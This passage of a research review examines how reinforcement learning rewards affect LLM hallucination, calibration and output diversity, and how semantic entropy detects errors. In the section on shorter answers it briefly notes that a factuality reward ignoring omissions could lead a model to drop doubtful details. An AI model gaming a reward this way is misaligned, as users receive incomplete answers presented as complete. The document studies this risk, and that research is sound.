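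However, SFT can lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues added a short SFT stage before RLCR, using uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. In the mathematics experiment, this stage reduced calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also reduced accuracy on those subjects from 51% to 44%. Wang and colleagues avoided this loss, possibly because their examples came from the model's own responses. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes another approach and also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

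### Shorter answers and new subjects

A reward that punishes false statements could also teach a model to say less, though the effect on length varies. FSPO's responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 231 tokens per response during training with FaithRL and 1,805 with GRPO. The FaithRL version was more accurate, so the extra text in the GRPO responses was probably of little use. These results come from short questions with a definite answer, where a vague reply gets no credit. The risk is greater with long answers, because a factuality score that ignores omissions rewards a model for leaving out doubtful details.

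How well the gains carry over to new subjects depends on the reward. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on the six other tests as on HotpotQA, though still less than half that of the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. FaithRL raised the distilled model's GSM8K score from 76% to 86%, but its HaluEval score only from 46% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Training the model to stay close to a passage seems to have helped it more with mathematics than with recognising false answers.

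TruthRL's effect carried over to other tests more consistently. Its training questions came only from CRAG, but wrong answers also fell sharply on the three other factual tests. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three, its wrong answers fell from 77% to 5%, but its right answers fell from 8% to 4%.

The benefit was smaller in larger models, which made fewer errors to begin with. When the models were given search results, the three-level reward reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 44% to 19% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 26% to 17% in Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model answered about 51% of questions correctly, averaged over all four tests, both before and after training.

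## Whether diverse reasoning costs factual accuracy

Trying several approaches helps a model solve a hard maths problem, but a factual question usually has one right answer, so a model that varies its answers must sometimes be wrong. Li and Ng argue that searching for rewarded answers keeps a model's output random and so makes hallucination more likely. Other researchers have found that training makes reasoning less varied, and that models can be both varied and accurate.

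### Measures of output diversity

Suppose a model attempts the same maths problem ten times, using five different sequences of steps. The right answer is 18, and the model gives 18 seven times, 20 twice and 16 once.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | Number of different final answers | 3 |
| Distinct solution paths | Number of different sequences of steps | 5 |
| Answer entropy | $-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of samples with answer $a$ | 0.80 |
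| pass@1 | Chance that one sample is right | 70% |
| pass@4 | Chance that at least one of four samples is right | 99% |

Entropy is zero when all the samples give the same answer and highest when they are spread evenly over many answers. Researchers also compute it for single tokens. Token entropy can be high even when every answer means the same thing, because a model can word one answer in many ways.

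If each sample has a chance $\rho$ of being right, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-\rho)^k .$$

Pass@4 measures diversity only indirectly, since a model that is always right by the same method scores 100%. It is more informative for comparing models with the same pass@1. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem and a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a pass@4 of 94%, and the second 50%.

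A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs. If a model gives the right year for the obscure botanist's death 30% of the time, ten samples will include that year 97% of the time, but the user won't know which year is right.

Solution paths are harder to count than answers. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) groups solution paths by "approach". Two solutions that both use induction share an approach even if their details differ, while a solution that cancels neighbouring terms of a sum uses a different one.

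### What the breadth theorems prove

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for a trade-off between accuracy and breadth. In its setup, a learner has a list of possible languages, each an infinite set of strings. The learner sees random examples from the real language, whose strings count as valid and stand for true statements, and has to generate new valid strings. The paper proves that for many collections of languages, no learner can both avoid invalid output and cover everything valid.

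The theorem concerns two goals, consistency and breadth. A learner is consistent if the chance that it can produce any invalid string falls to zero as it sees more examples. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen rises to one.

A simple example shows the conflict between breadth and accuracy. Suppose the valid strings are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown $-m$ upwards, and the lowest example so far is −50. A learner that outputs −51 may be wrong, but one that never goes below the lowest number it has seen will always miss valid numbers if the language is all the integers. More examples can lower that minimum, but the same problem remains. A learner that gives up breadth can safely output large positive numbers, which are valid either way.

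The theorem covers every collection of languages that isn't "identifiable in the limit", meaning that no learner can reliably settle on the right language from valid examples alone. Most interesting collections are of this kind. The theorem applies to any system that generates text one token at a time, including language models. But consistency without breadth is possible for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

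These standards are absolute, which limits what the theorem implies for real models. A model violates consistency if it gives even one invalid string a probability of one in a trillion. A language model that gives every token a nonzero probability therefore fails, however narrow its usual output is. The theorem doesn't give an error rate or show that making a model's output slightly more varied would add errors.

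The conflict also disappears if the learner sees examples labelled as invalid. In the number example, learning that −51 is invalid and −50 is valid shows where the language begins. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner with such examples can achieve both goals for any countable collection of languages. They suggest that post-training feedback could serve the same purpose.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) extended the theory by allowing errors to continue at a limited rate. The learner outputs one string after each example. Its hallucination rate is the long-run share of its outputs that are invalid, and its breadth is the share of the language it eventually produces. The most breadth any learner can guarantee is 1/2, because it can't repeat the examples, which may use up the other half of the language.

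They proved that for any breadth $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/2 and any hallucination rate $\beta$ above zero, there is a collection where a learner can achieve both figures but can't improve on either, even by sacrificing the other. For example, with $\alpha=1/4$ and $\beta=10\%$, a learner can cover a quarter of the language with 10% of its outputs invalid, but it can't reduce its errors by covering less or increase its coverage by tolerating more errors.

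These collections are uncountable and specially constructed, so they have little bearing on real text. For countable collections, which include any set of languages that computer programs can define, earlier work had shown that a learner can reach a breadth of 1/2 with finitely many errors. The conflict that Kalavasis and colleagues found therefore comes from requiring complete or nearly complete coverage.

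### Whether seeking rewards requires randomness

Li and Ng's Theorem 4.2 states that, in reinforcement learning, a model maximising a right-or-wrong reward must keep the entropy of its output above some minimum. They argue that this increases the probability of hallucinated outputs.

The proof begins with a reasonable point: a model that is rarely right has to sample widely to find a right answer. It then requires every unexplored output $y$ to keep a probability of at least $\epsilon$:

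$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ge\epsilon .$$

A model that meets this condition for several outputs can't put all its probability on one of them, so its entropy is above zero. But the proof assumes this exploration, and nothing in the reward enforces it. The reward is highest when the model is always right, which is possible with zero entropy. Theorem 4.3, about a model stuck on one wrong answer, describes what can happen when exploration stops.

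The minimum entropy can also be very small. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and an unexplored answer 1% of the time, it meets the condition for $\epsilon=1\%$ with an entropy of only 0.056, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Entropy also doesn't measure errors, since a model that alternates between three valid proofs has the same entropy as one that alternates between three wrong dates.

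Even if a model does need to explore during training, it doesn't follow that it must still answer at random afterwards.

### Training makes reasoning less varied

Both SFT and reinforcement learning tend to make a model's outputs less diverse. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over 30,000 maths examples. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from copies of the model saved during training, and measured the share of distinct answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how similar the solutions were in meaning. Diversity fell on all three measures as training went on, until the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

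Pass@1 kept rising during training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The researchers then averaged the weights of the final model with those of a copy saved after the first training pass. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final model and a higher pass@k than the early copy, so the gain in accuracy did not require losing so much diversity.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's reasoning because a right-or-wrong reward treats a model that uses several correct methods the same as one that uses only one. Suppose a model solves a problem by proof A 30% of the time and by proof B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Removing the failures and keeping the ratio would give 75% A and 25% B. That model would always be right, but so would one that only used A. In a simplified setting, Dang and colleagues proved that GRPO without a drift penalty ends up using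 only one of several equally good options, because whichever option gets reinforced first is sampled more often and so gets reinforced again.

With a drift penalty, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so A and B keep their ratio of three to one. The penalty can preserve the original variety among right answers but not increase it.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trace the loss of diversity to the form of KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. This form heavily penalises putting probability on wrong answers but hardly penalises leaving out right ones. They trained models to write formal proofs with a range of alternative divergences. The settings closest to ordinary reinforcement learning had the highest success rate on a single try (pass@1), while those that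 penalised omissions more were the most likely to find at least one proof in 256 tries (pass@256). This trade-off is acceptable when a program rejects the failed proofs, but no such program checks the answer when a user asks for the date of an event.

The narrowing also spreads to questions that the model can't answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared the number of distinct answers that two models gave to maths questions during reinforcement learning with the number that the original models gave in as many samples. The models in training gave fewer distinct answers even to questions they had never answered correctly. GRPO makes no direct update on a question when every answer is wrong, so this narrowing must have come from training on other questions.

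Training that reduces the variety of a model's reasoning is clearly not enough to prevent hallucination. Most of the reasoning models that Li and Ng tested were less truthful than their ordinary counterparts, and Yao and colleagues found some that repeated the same faulty reasoning. If varied reasoning were the main cause of hallucination, this training should have made the models more truthful. But these comparisons don't show that reducing variety causes hallucination, because the models differed in many other ways.

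### When diversity and accuracy rise together

To counter the narrowing, Song, Kempe and Munos added a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ for an answer that the model had given $N$ times to a question, so rarer answers earned more. This helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test results. Versions that also discouraged frequent answers did better than ordinary GRPO on nearly all measures, from pass@1 to pass@32. More exploration can therefore improve both accuracy and diversity on maths problems.

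Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, report a correlation of 0.74 between diversity and accuracy within tasks. They trained models to reason from several people's points of view and rewarded both varied wording and correct answers. The training questions were about opinions, ethics and ambiguous situations, where considering several viewpoints obviously helps.

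Their detailed results are less consistent than the correlation suggests. For the distilled Qwen 7B model, adding the diversity reward to GRPO increased diversity on all six main tests, but average accuracy fell by 0.2 points. For the distilled Llama 8B model, average accuracy rose by 1.3 points with the same reward. Adding DPO after SFT cut the Qwen model's average diversity score from 81 to 65, and the model's accuracy rose slightly. The diversity score measures variation in the text of the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers varied.

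Diverse reasoning may help only when the reasoning is sound. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on eight maths problems. Llama 3.2 3B nearly reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and had gained 11 points on MATH-500 by then. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach the same stage and gained 30 points. Llama's solutions were more varied, so diversity alone did not predict which model would improve more on new problems.

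The researchers then had a judge model mark each solution as faithful if its reasoning supported its final answer. This is different from faithfulness to a source document. Much of Llama's diversity came from unfaithful solutions. In mathematics, science and graph problems alike, the model that generalised best had the most diversity among its faithful solutions. This is a correlation across a few models with very different pretraining, but it makes sense, because unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is unlikely to work on another problem.

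Varied training text can also slow the learning of facts, at least at first. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained tiny models on artificial sequences that combined 100 facts with ten kinds of context. When each fact appeared in more contexts, the models took longer to recall it in those contexts, but they all eventually reached perfect recall. In new contexts, models trained on more varied text did worse at first but later overtook the others. Some models trained on very little variety never learned to recall the facts in new contexts. The delay from varied text was temporary, but it would matter to a developer who stopped training early.

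### Using disagreement to detect errors

Varied answers can reveal that a model is guessing, as the three different birthdays for Kalai did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a widely used method based on this idea. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
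2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

In the simplest version, the probability of a group $C_i$ is its share of the samples, and the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i).$$

A high value means the model's answers disagree in meaning and are more likely to be wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treats different wordings as different answers.

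Grouping can go wrong. In one example, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so it treated a correct answer as a likely error. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* replaces strict groups with partial membership, partly because strict grouping can depend on the order in which a program compares the answers.

Semantic entropy, like other checks that compare samples, misses errors that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues intended it only for detecting arbitrary errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning.

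### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly. A tester samples ten answers to each question and takes the most common one as the model's answer. When either model is right, all ten samples agree.

The models differ only in their errors. The botanist died in 1874. The first model answers 1912 four times, 1880 three times, 1874 twice and 1869 once, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.28. The second answers 1912 all ten times, so its entropy is zero. Each model's other errors follow the same pattern. The tester now substitutes "I don't know" for any answer with an entropy above 0.5.

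| | Errors vary | Errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Right, before the check | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, before the check | 40 | 40 |
| Right, after the check | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, after the check | 0 | 40 |
| Abstains, after the check | 40 | 0 |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The second model is no less accurate than the first, but its lack of diversity hides its errors.

Real models make both kinds of error. If a share $s$ of a model's errors are identical in every sample, then

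$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

A repeated error has an entropy of zero, so at best it ties with a right answer, and a tie counts as half in AUROC. If 40% of the errors repeat, even a perfect method of grouping answers can't score above 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79, which means that at most 42% of the errors in their tests were repeated. Their models dated from 2023 or earlier, and newer post-training may have changed that share.

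*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often post-training removes the disagreement that these checks need. On 40% of TruthfulQA questions, all ten of a post-trained model's answers fell into one group. Sampling more answers or raising the temperature had little effect. The share was 46% with three samples, and 38% with ten at a temperature of 1.5. For those questions, semantic entropy is zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. Token entropy did slightly better, at 0.60, because the model's choice of words still carried some information.

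The 40% figure is uncertain because it depends on how answers are grouped. Liu grouped them by the word pairs they shared. Grouping them by text embeddings, which represent meaning numerically, gave 79%, but that may be too high because embeddings can treat contradictory answers as similar. Both figures also include questions the model consistently answered correctly, as a developer would want.

Comparisons between training stages are more useful. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 1% for the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. In another family of models, the share rose from 0% after pretraining to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for Tülu 3 after DPO and reinforcement learning, so training with a preference loss doesn't always reduce diversity much. The details of the training seem to matter more than whether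 it includes a preference loss.

### Reasoning paths and factual answers

Researchers use "diversity" to describe both a model's reasoning paths and its final answers, but only varied answers necessarily limit accuracy. If a question has one right answer and the model's most common answer appears in seven of ten samples, at most seven samples can be right. Making the answers agree removes that limit but doesn't make them correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

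Varied reasoning paths do not reduce factual accuracy. A model might recall the year of a botanist's death from an obituary on one path, and calculate it from a birth date and an age at death on another. Both can lead to 1874. Their agreement is good evidence for that year if the paths rely on separate facts, but not if both start from the same false memory.

The case for a trade-off between diverse reasoning and factual accuracy is much weaker when reasoning paths are considered separately from final answers. The breadth theorems concern coverage of all valid outputs, so they are more relevant to a request with many right answers, such as naming botanists who died in 1874, than to a question about one person. They don't rule out a model reaching the same date by several routes. Theorem 4.2 at most gives a reason to vary answers during training when the model is still usually wrong.

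Dang and colleagues found that training narrows both a model's reasoning and its answers, but most of the evidence for this narrowing comes from mathematics. The positive results from Wang, Fan and colleagues and from Rahman and colleagues concern varied reasoning, so they are not a reason to want a model to vary its answer to a factual question.

Semantic entropy depends only on a model's answers, and it works only if they agree when the model has the information and disagree when it doesn't. Making all the answers more varied would damage the check as much as making them all the same, because right answers would then vary as much as wrong ones. A bonus for new answers could have this effect on factual questions if it continued after the model had learned the right answer. Song, Kempe and Munos avoid part of the problem by removing the bonus when every answer in a group is right.

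None of these experiments increased the variety of a model's reasoning and then tested its recall of obscure facts. Such a test would need to record the reasoning paths and the answers separately and check whether wrong answers still varied more than right ones.
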